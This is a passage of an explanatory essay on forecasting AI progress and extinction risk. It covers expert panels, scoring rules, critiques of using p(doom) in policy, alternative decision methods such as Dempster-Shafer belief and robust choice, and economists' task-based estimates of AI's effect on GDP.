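In the panel's first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, if one expert expects a technology in 2035 and another in 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years, the variance within each forecast is 25. The variance between their central dates is also 25, because each lies five years from the average of 2040. The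 total variance is 50, or a standard deviation of about seven years. Quoting only one expert's range would understate this uncertainty, and quoting only the average or median date would leave it out.

The experts' forecasts were mostly far more cautious than the warnings of imminent superintelligence from the heads of AI companies. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that recent results, such as those on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made from competitive programming problems, suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The error is in the same direction as in the 2022 tournament, even though panellists answering in 2025 had seen three more years of rapid progress.

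*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The median answer gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2022 the superforecasters had generally expected slower progress than the experts, but their date is now slightly earlier. This again suggests that the dispute about extinction is not mainly about when capable AI will arrive.

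The panel also produced a clear case of false precision, which critics caught quickly. The institute had told readers that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days. But panellists had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of progress at the end of 2030.

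The share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of the panel will misjudge it as rapid, would answer 23%. So would an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid, and the answers don't show which view an expert holds. After readers including the critic titotal complained, the Forecasting Research Institute replaced the probability in its report with a statement about what share of panellists would choose each scenario, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The number had a sound basis as an answer to the question the institute asked, but the report had presented it as the answer to a different question. Readers could find the mistake because the institute had published the original question.

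### How the scale changes the answer

The research for the same tournament included the survey of the public in which "1 in X" answers came out 600,000 times lower than percentages. That result is also a problem for the 3% and 0.38% estimates, because tournament participants answered in percentages. If percentages pull people towards the range from 1 to 99, the experts' answer may partly reflect the response format.

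A member of the institute's staff, replying to this worry under the tournament announcement, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller for the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had settled views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the experts' 3% fell ten-thousandfold on the other scale, to about 1 in 330,000, the effect would still be much weaker than the one among the public.

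The survey does not show which scale gave more accurate answers. The examples shown to people who answered in odds may have biased them towards tiny numbers. One commenter thought the examples mattered more than the scale. He proposed showing one group examples in odds, mostly of common events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die, and another group examples in percentages, including some tiny ones. Another commenter thought the two scales would still produce different answers, since people see odds mostly in lotteries and percentages mostly in elections. He thought some people want to say "possible but extremely unlikely" and choose whatever number on the scale seems to mean that.

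The sceptics of 2023 fit this description fairly well. Their final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a 20,000-fold range, within a group chosen for having similar views. The concerned group's final estimates ran from 2.4% to 55%, a range of about 23-fold. Both groups had spent weeks thinking about the question. People seem much better at telling a 20% risk from a 40% one than at telling one in a thousand from one in a million, at least when they have no data on how often such things happen.

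### What rounding costs

The best evidence that small differences between probabilities carry information comes from geopolitical forecasting. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world events and rounded them to match the vaguer expressions that intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" or "remote". Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, on questions that resolved soon, or on one choice of scoring rule. The difference between 60% and 70% therefore appears to be meaningful for ordinary political questions, contrary to a common complaint.

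The Brier score, the usual scoring rule for such tournaments, shows how that finding works. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The term (q − p)² is the error added by forecasting q when the true probability is p. Rounding a correct forecast of 73% down to 70% adds 0.03², or 0.0009. Over hundreds of thousands of forecasts, that increase shows up clearly if the forecasters could tell 73% from 70%. If they couldn't, rounding would not increase the error on average.

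By the same formula, rounding a 3% risk of extinction to zero worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0009, the same amount as saying 70% instead of 73%. Rounding 0.38% to zero worsens it by about 0.000014. Scott Alexander criticised the tournament in Astral Codex Ten for offering little reward for getting very small probabilities right, and the formula shows why such rewards are so weak. The logarithmic score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the penalty for a forecast of zero is unlimited if the event occurs. But that penalty would never be applied after extinction, and it would take a very large number of comparable forecasts to show that somebody's small probabilities were too high.

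The long time horizon also makes it hard to apply the rounding result to these forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on human forecasting concerns geopolitical events within two years. In one large comparison involving superforecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Philip Tetlock, a co-author of both the rounding study and the tournament, has also worked with colleagues on a study of 25-year forecasts. On some types of question, experts still did better than simple extrapolation from base rates, though they were much less accurate than on two-year forecasts. Nobody has comparable results for 80-year forecasts.

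The rounding study supports fine distinctions in forecasts such as whether an AI system will pass a given test by next year, where mid-range probabilities are common and the answer is known soon. It does not support the second digit of 0.38%. For extinction, the tournament could not confirm even that "about one in a hundred" is a better estimate than both "one in ten" and "one in a thousand".

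## Whether governments should use extinction probabilities, and what could replace them

In July 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely at all on numbers like those from the extinction tournament. They maintained that forecasts of extinction from AI are guesses, that nobody can tell whose guesses are good, and that officials should not base costly rules on them. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. People trust other probabilities more readily because many of them, such as an insurer's, come from a tested method.

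### Three ways to support a number

Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by counting similar past events, deducing the answer from a reliable theory, or appealing to personal judgement.

Counting past cases works well for car accidents. An insurer looks at a reference class of similar drivers, and choosing a different group might shift the estimate by about 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have treated the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps to predict whether anyone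 will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since no reference class is ever uniquely correct. But the difference in degree is large. In the 2023 debates between concerned and sceptical forecasters, the two sides reasoned from different kinds of past event, and their final estimates were more than a hundredfold apart.

Deduction works when the forecaster understands the mechanism. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out what the man is looking for and how. Scientists can do something similar for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory covers technological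 progress or politics. Some forecasters have tried to deduce AI's computing needs from the brain's, as the biological anchors model did, but they can't deduce from this whether people would lose control of AI.

That leaves judgement as the basis for extinction probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, the upper quartile of the AI experts' answers was at least a hundred times the lower quartile of the superforecasters'. The forecasters' explanations were mostly speculation that anyone could produce. Some imagined AI persuading people to hand over critical systems, and others imagined it going into space for resources and leaving Earth alone. Even a forecaster with a good model would have to estimate the chance that the model is wrong, and could not get that estimate from the model itself.

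### Finding out whose small numbers are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's small probabilities without an explanation, because in practice no record can reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always reports the true probability. G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and otherwise does the same as F. They estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better score than G under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

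Their calculation depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that F and G answer different questions. When the true probability p is below 1%, F's expected lead over G on the logarithmic score, with ln for the natural logarithm, is

p × ln(p ÷ 0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.99).

Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1%, this is about 0.0025. Only one question in a hundred has so low a probability, and on the rest F and G say the same thing, so the average lead over all questions is 0.000025. The number of forecasts needed is then roughly

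1.645² × (variance of the difference between their scores) ÷ (average lead)²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives a 95% chance. If F and G answer different questions, the luck of which events happened swamps F's tiny lead. If they answer the same questions, that luck affects both equally and cancels.

| Questions | F's average lead | Variance of the difference | Forecasts needed |
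|---|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, any probability | 0.000025 | 0.5 | About 2 billion |
| Same for both, any probability | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | About 100,000 |
| Same for both, all under 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | About 1,100 |

The 2 billion figure is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million because they left out the constants. Changing the design matters far more, since it cuts the number by a factor of 20,000, and asking only about rare events cuts it by a further factor of 100. With the Brier score, the trillion falls to about 80,000 for the same mix of questions and about 800 for rare events. These figures use a bell-curve approximation, which is rough here because only five or six of the 1,100 events would happen. But G would have forecast 1% for each event, implying that eleven would happen, and a reader could see that gap without a scoring rule.

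Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who says 1% with one who says one in a million. If a forecaster says 1% on 300 questions whose true probabilities are near one in a million, almost certainly none of the events will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

So forecasters who exaggerate small risks can be caught, at least in principle. In practice, 1,100 questions about rare events is a lot, since the whole 2022 tournament had 172 questions on all subjects. A more serious difficulty is that the questions would have to be about events with a historical record, such as dam failures, coups or bankruptcies. A forecaster could predict those very well and still exaggerate the danger from AI, because the belief about AI has a different basis. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster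 who predicts elections well and then predicts an alien landing. Nobody would believe the second prediction, since skill at elections need not carry over. A better-designed test therefore doesn't make up for the missing reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that rewarding people for predicting each other's answers, as the tournament did, has worked in other settings, such as estimating the effects of Covid-19 policies. The method assumes that extra effort brings people closer to the truth, which is doubtful when there is little evidence to find. The published medians also give the next participants an obvious answer to copy, so future estimates could converge even if they learn nothing new.

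They also suspect that the guesses are biased upwards. People often become AI researchers because they believe the technology will change the world, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Their argument about scoring is weaker. They argue that the logarithmic score penalises underestimates of rare events so heavily that an unsure forecaster does best to report a figure towards the top of their range. They explain in a footnote that the best report is strictly the mean, so someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1.99% should report 1%. But the mean is also the right figure for most decisions, as the coin-toss objection to Bates's essay showed, so reporting it is not clearly a bias.

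### What a government has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments, unlike people betting on a horse race, must give reasons for the probabilities they act on, because a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials stop developers from releasing AI models openly, they have to explain the sacrifice to the people and companies who would have benefited. Citing a median forecast of 3% is a poor explanation if the forecasters cannot justify that number.

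The choice of probability could matter a great deal. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes preventing extinction the top priority at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe. They also doubt that officials read the numbers as forecasters intend. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

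They have no objection to academics forecasting extinction as research, and think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their argument about legitimacy therefore doesn't apply to a philanthropic foundation, though their argument about evidence still does. For governments, they recommend forecasts of milestones, such as test results or effects on jobs, where forecasters can build up a relevant record.

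Forecasts of milestones can also be uninformative or wrong. In 2024 the Metaculus forecast for human-machine "intelligence parity" before 2040 was 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Both groups in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI's progress on such tests, though the error was clear within three years.

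### The replies

Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to single events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. They object that the current estimates of extinction risk are too poor for governments to use, though they say better evidence could change that.

People who work in forecasting have replied that governments cannot avoid estimates. Officials have to divide money between asteroids, climate change and AI, and being able to calculate the asteroid risk doesn't make it the most important. Tracking a forecast over time can also summarise confusing news. The Metaculus forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% on 15 December 2021 to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both ways. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example shows that a number can be useful before a unique event, but it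 tells us less about extinction, because wars have many precedents and the invasion question was settled within weeks.

A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a bigger problem for its conclusion that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the danger is negligible, but wanted policies that also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That is reasonable where liberty is concerned, but a government that does nothing also exposes people to a danger they have not agreed to.

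Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how an action would change the risk, which p(doom) does not show. For asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable as part of normal business. In the 2023 debates, for example, some estimates fell because politicians had begun to notice AI. If governments had relaxed in response, they would have removed the reason for the drop.

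### Two ways of reporting the same belief

Some of the disagreement may come from people using the same words differently. Richard Ngo, in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), described two conventions for discussing unprecedented events. Under "inside view norms", you report what your own model of the world implies. Under "Knightian norms", you first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that you cannot identify. Ngo thinks this adjustment is sensible for questions about the distant future. If someone had been asked 200 years ago which science would be moving fastest in 2023, they could have listed every science they knew and still missed computer science.

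Suppose one person says they are 90% sure that AI will destroy humanity, meaning that humanity has hardly any way to survive in their model. A second person, who expects every figure to include the adjustment, thinks the first is claiming to predict the future with impossible accuracy. They argue about whether anyone could know such a thing and never discuss the reasons for the forecast. Ngo writes that this happened in his debate with Yudkowsky. He advises people to make claims about their models, such as "I see very few plausible paths by which we survive", and to say whether a percentage includes the adjustment.

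Commenters under Ngo's post disputed the common assumption that the adjustment always lowers the risk. A simple formula shows why they were right:

adjusted probability = trust in the model × the model's answer + (1 − trust) × the answer you would give without the model.

If a model implies a 90% probability of extinction but you trust it only 30%, your adjusted figure is about 31% if you would otherwise have said 5%, and 62% if you would otherwise have said 50%. Doubting the model therefore reassures only people who already had some other reason to feel safe. Ngo's defence of the adjustment doesn't settle what the estimate without the model should be, and the concerned and sceptical groups disagree about that estimate for AI.

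### Regulating without probabilities

Lawyers have dealt with the same problem in other fields. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and on what basis anyone could choose. He notes that people's choices may reveal the probabilities they assign, but so do the choices of his two Labradors, and nobody concludes that the dogs know the odds. Still, he thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation. Officials can often give at least a range, such as above 1% and below 5%, a situation he calls bounded uncertainty.

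A range of estimates may be enough to justify a decision. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it even if they can't say which part of the range is likeliest. Economists call this breakeven analysis. Similarly, a $1 billion safety measure pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by more than one in 100,000. An official who has no idea whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% might still be able to judge whether the measure does that much. But if the stakes are large enough, almost any measure passes this test, as in Pascal's wager.

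Where no range is available, some philosophers recommend the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In one of their examples, the first gamble pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks wise. The philosopher John Rawls defended the rule only for cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and cannot accept the worst outcome of the alternatives.

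AI arguably meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, but not the one about gains. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. Precautions can also create uncertain dangers. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by guarding against it. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million, banning it would be silly. This method requires rough estimates of how good or bad the outcomes would be, but not of their probabilities. But people disagree about how bad extinction would be, as well as how likely it is, especially over whether to count future generations.

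### Belief and plausibility

Ngo thought the best way to report a figure under Knightian norms was to give a percentage for true, a percentage for false and a remainder for what one cannot assess. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) develops nearly the same idea for policymakers, using an established branch of mathematics called Dempster-Shafer theory. Lohn is a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

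Lohn distinguishes three questions about the next roll of a six-sided die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? You know of one star on six sides, so your belief is 1/6.
- How likely is a star? One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable probability is 1/3.
- How far is a star still possible? Only two sides are known to be blank, so the plausibility is 4/6.

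The gap between belief and plausibility, here 3/6, measures ignorance. If you saw the other three sides, belief, plausibility and probability would all be equal. The probability is the least secure of the three, because it depends on the assumption that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen. If you gave each hidden side an even chance of a star, the probability would be 5/12.

Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one, for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. A 25% chance of catastrophe could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], where the expert claims to know everything relevant, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the expert claims to know almost nothing. Two groups whose probabilities are 0.1% and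 25% could even agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree only about the case against it, for example if they held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups of 2023, whose arguments suggest that they did disagree about the case for catastrophe.

Combining experts' estimates is the hard part. Lohn takes one expert who is 15% confident of catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. Suppose both assign the rest of their confidence to no catastrophe, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Their conflict is the remaining 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

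Dempster's rule shares out the conflict in proportion by dividing by 1 − 0.29, so the combined belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 0.03 while plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. The answers differ much more if the experts meant something else by their 15% and 20%.

| What the experts' figures mean | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
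|---|---|---|---|
| They are certain of no catastrophe for the rest | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| They are certain of no catastrophe for the rest | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| They know nothing about the rest | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| They are certain, but the analyst trusts them only 30% | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| They are certain, but the analyst trusts them only 30% | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

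Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it treats the experts as independent sources of evidence. Each thinks catastrophe unlikely, so each adds evidence against it. Ordinary probability gives the same answer if both experts started from 50%. If they had started from 1% and independent evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, the same calculation would give about 81%. Experts in AI safety mostly read the same papers and talk to one another, so neither 4.2% nor 81% is appropriate. For experts who have seen the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives an answer between the two estimates.

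Lohn admits that the rules can give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that no rule is always right. He also acknowledges that asking for belief and plausibility is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts may be worse at estimating these than probabilities, which they have practised more. He argues that the aim is to communicate risk better, not just to measure it. He proposes that officials keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and also ask how strong the evidence is for it and against it.

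Those are good questions, and answering them in words would probably help a minister more than the numbers. Plausibility is easy to misread, because anything that nobody has evidence against has a plausibility of 1. By this measure, the second of the two experts at 25% would report that extinction is 99.7% plausible. Lohn expects that such alarming figures may motivate more aggressive policy. That should trouble anyone worried about false precision, since the figure comes almost entirely from ignorance. The method also gives a government no rule for what to do when belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%, which is a problem with any range of probabilities.

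### Written scenarios with estimates attached

The proposals so far assume that people can at least name the bad outcomes. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the worst dangers of AI may be ones nobody has yet imagined, and they warn against treating the worst event on record as the worst that could happen.

They borrow their method from terrorism insurance. American insurers must estimate their losses from attacks that the authorities make up. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and the wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres across the city. Insurers must estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' compensation, even though no such attack had ever happened.

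Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this repeatedly for AI. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit organisation or an insurer, writes a detailed scenario. Underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause, and adjust earlier estimates after real events. They should work independently of the scenario writers, so that the people who imagined a disaster do not also judge how likely it is. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and writes the next one. A scenario's expected yearly loss is its yearly probability multiplied by its cost, so one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of $500 billion adds $50 million. An analyst who relied only on history would count it as zero.

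Detail makes the losses easier to estimate, because an underwriter can look up which buildings stand near the street corner. It helps less with the probability. The chance of that exact bomb at that exact hour is practically zero, so the scenario has to represent a class of similar attacks, and choosing the class brings back the reference-class problem. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked mainly to estimate losses. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that their process should improve on using history alone, but their proof relies on assumptions, such as that nobody forgets an imagined scenario, and they have not tested the process. They accept that it cannot remove the deepest uncertainty. I expect it to work best for disasters of the size that insurers already handle, such as a failure of the power grid, and worst for extinction, because no policyholders would survive.

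### Choosing actions that do well in several futures

Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, recommend that governments treat the arrival of AGI in the same way. They argue that governments should choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and look for actions that work across them. The researchers disclose that language models did most of the drafting under their direction.

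An invented example shows how such a choice works. The numbers stand for gains and losses to society in arbitrary units.

| Policy | If AI's dangers prove small | If they prove large |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | −100 |
| Compulsory testing and security | −2 | −50 |
| A halt to development | −45 | −10 |

Under the maximin rule, officials would choose the halt, because its worst result is −45 and the others' are −50 and −100. Another approach is to measure how far each policy falls short of the best one in each possible future, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. That policy is testing, with a largest regret of 40 units, compared with 45 for a halt and 90 for no new rules. Testing also has the highest expected value for any probability of large dangers between about 4% and 52%. Officials who put the probability at 5% and officials who put it at 50%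 could therefore agree on testing without settling on one probability.

Officials who put the danger at 0.1% would still prefer no new rules. With robust choice, people only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below a threshold. The threshold depends on estimates of cost, which can also be falsely precise. If testing cost ten units instead of two, it would be better than no rules only if the probability were above about 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to adopt policies that help across a range of risks is a version of this approach. They are confident that a halt would increase the danger, which amounts to putting a different number in the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

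Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to answer questions that bear on a decision. An official learns little from a 20% chance of some event unless the forecaster also estimates how a policy would change it. Such an estimate would also answer the complaint that p(doom) has no baseline. They want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider. Their examples are AI systems that can complete several-week software projects on their own, or that automate more than half of AI research. Unlike extinction, people can observe these developments in time to act.

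Someone has to be able to measure them, however, and the companies that hold the best data on how much AI is contributing to AI research have commercial reasons not to share it. Sarma and colleagues suggest industry agreements, or sharing arrangements that governments help to set up. They also acknowledge that some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, AGI may arrive before much of the preparation is done, and governments will have to make their most important decisions without the evidence they planned to wait for.

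## AI's effect on GDP: one formula, very different answers

Governments that refuse to use extinction probabilities still have to forecast economic growth, because their budgets depend on it. Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely, even though they have long records of output and many of them use the same formula to turn savings on particular jobs into a gain for the whole economy. The economists Haskel and Corrado report projections of AI's effect on output per worker that range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year over a decade. Most of the studies behind these projections use "task accounting", which adds up the savings task by task.

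### From tasks to the whole economy

The lowest projection comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States over ten years. TFP growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain.

His method relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10%. The economy can then produce the same bookkeeping with fewer people and machines, and use the rest for something else, so it gains about 0.2%. In general,

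gain in TFP = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu estimated the share from two studies. Eloundou and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to rate 19,265 work tasks by how much of each one AI could do. Acemoglu dropped every task rated half or less and weighted the rest by wages, which left 19.9% of GDP "exposed" to AI. But companies won't use AI where it costs more than it saves. For computer vision, software that interprets images, Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that AI was worth buying for 23% of the exposed tasks. Acemoglu applied that 23% to every kind of AI, which made the affected share 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6%.

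For the cost saving he averaged two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that people finished short writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service staff at one company resolved problems about 14% faster with an AI assistant. The average is 27%, but that is a saving on labour, and labour is only part of the cost of a task. Acemoglu's adjustment brought the total saving down to 14.4%, which implies a labour share of about 53.3%. Putting the four inputs together gives

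0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.533 = 0.0066,

or 0.66% over the whole decade, about 0.06 of a percentage point a year. Companies would also invest more, so he expected GDP to rise by 0.93% to 1.16%, or by up to 1.56% if they invested as heavily as they had in earlier waves of automation.

He thought 0.66% might be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, whereas much real work, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, depends on context. He classed at most 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and assumed AI would save a quarter as much on the harder ones. That multiplies the estimate by 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.8, lowering it to 0.53%.

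### Other people's inputs

Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the answer. Someone could reasonably put 40% of tasks in the exposed group, expect AI to be profitable in half of them, and assume a labour saving of 40%, as in the writing experiment. With the same labour share, the gain is

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.533 = 0.043,

or about 4.3%, more than six times Acemoglu's figure.

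Within months of the calculation's first appearance, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reworked it in *AI and Growth* (2024). They kept the formula and collected a range of published values for three of the inputs. For labour's share they used 57%, which they took from Acemoglu.

| Calculation | Exposed | Profitable | Labour saving | Labour share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
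| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53% | 0.66% |
| The illustration above | 40% | 50% | 40% | 53% | 4.3% |
| Aghion and Bunel, lowest | 18.5% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.65% |
| Aghion and Bunel, central | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest | 68% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 12.4% |

Acemoglu presented 0.66% as an upper bound, but it is almost equal to Aghion and Bunel's lowest estimate. Their central estimate is about ten times as high. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of that gap comes from the share of tasks exposed to AI, a third from the share of those tasks where AI is profitable and a sixth from the cost saving.

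Estimates of exposure differ partly because they define it differently. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, while Acemoglu counted only tasks that AI could mostly do. The wider definition is defensible, but it includes tasks where AI helps only a little, and a 40% saving is probably too high for those.

Aghion and Bunel make the stronger case on profitability. The 23% is the share that would be profitable at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, an estimate of the recent trend in computing prices, the share rises to about 50% within ten years. If they fall by 50% a year, it reaches about 80%. Acemoglu left cheaper computing out of his main estimate because he doubted that better chips would lower the cost of using AI in proportion. When he allowed for it separately, the gain was still only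 about 0.9%.

To estimate the saving, Acemoglu used the 14% average from the customer service experiment, while Aghion and Bunel used the 25% that workers in the same experiment reached after a few months with the assistant. They also included an experiment in which programmers built a simple web server 55.8% faster with an AI tool. Acemoglu had left it out because he thought its result was unlikely to apply widely. Their three figures, 55.8%, 40% and 25%, average about 40%.

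Aghion and Bunel call their central figure of 0.68 points a year a "median", but they got it by choosing one value for each input, two of them at or near the top of their ranges. If every value in each range were equally likely and the inputs were unrelated, the average would be about 0.43 points a year. As a cross-check, they estimated the gain if AI repeated earlier booms. Matching the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth, and matching the American computer boom that began in the 1990s would add 0.8. Both comparisons assume that AI belongs among the most successful technologies of the past century, which is the question at issue.

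A year earlier, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) had published a much-quoted report for the investment bank Goldman Sachs, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They estimated that widespread use of AI could raise American labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years and eventually add 7% to global GDP. They warned that the effect could be much smaller or larger, depending on the difficulty of the tasks AI can do and the number of jobs it automates.

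Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* gives two figures in one sentence that are easy to confuse. An extra 1.5 points of growth a year for ten years would make output per worker about 16% higher, while the 7% is a one-off rise in the level of world output. The bank's later *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that AI will add 0.4 points to American growth by 2034. This figure is lower because it estimates AI's effect by a specific date. A journalist could correctly quote either 1.5 or 0.4 as the bank's view.

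The same forecast also has different values for TFP, labour productivity and GDP. Acemoglu's 0.06 points a year of TFP is the same prediction as the 0.12 points of labour productivity that Haskel and Corrado attribute to him, because extra investment also raises output per worker. *Miracle or Myth*, an OECD study, reports both measures. It combines gains on individual tasks with likely adoption rates, follows the effects as industries buy from one another, and estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. The TFP range is well above Acemoglu's estimate, and Aghion and Bunel's central figure is just above it.

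### Measured savings

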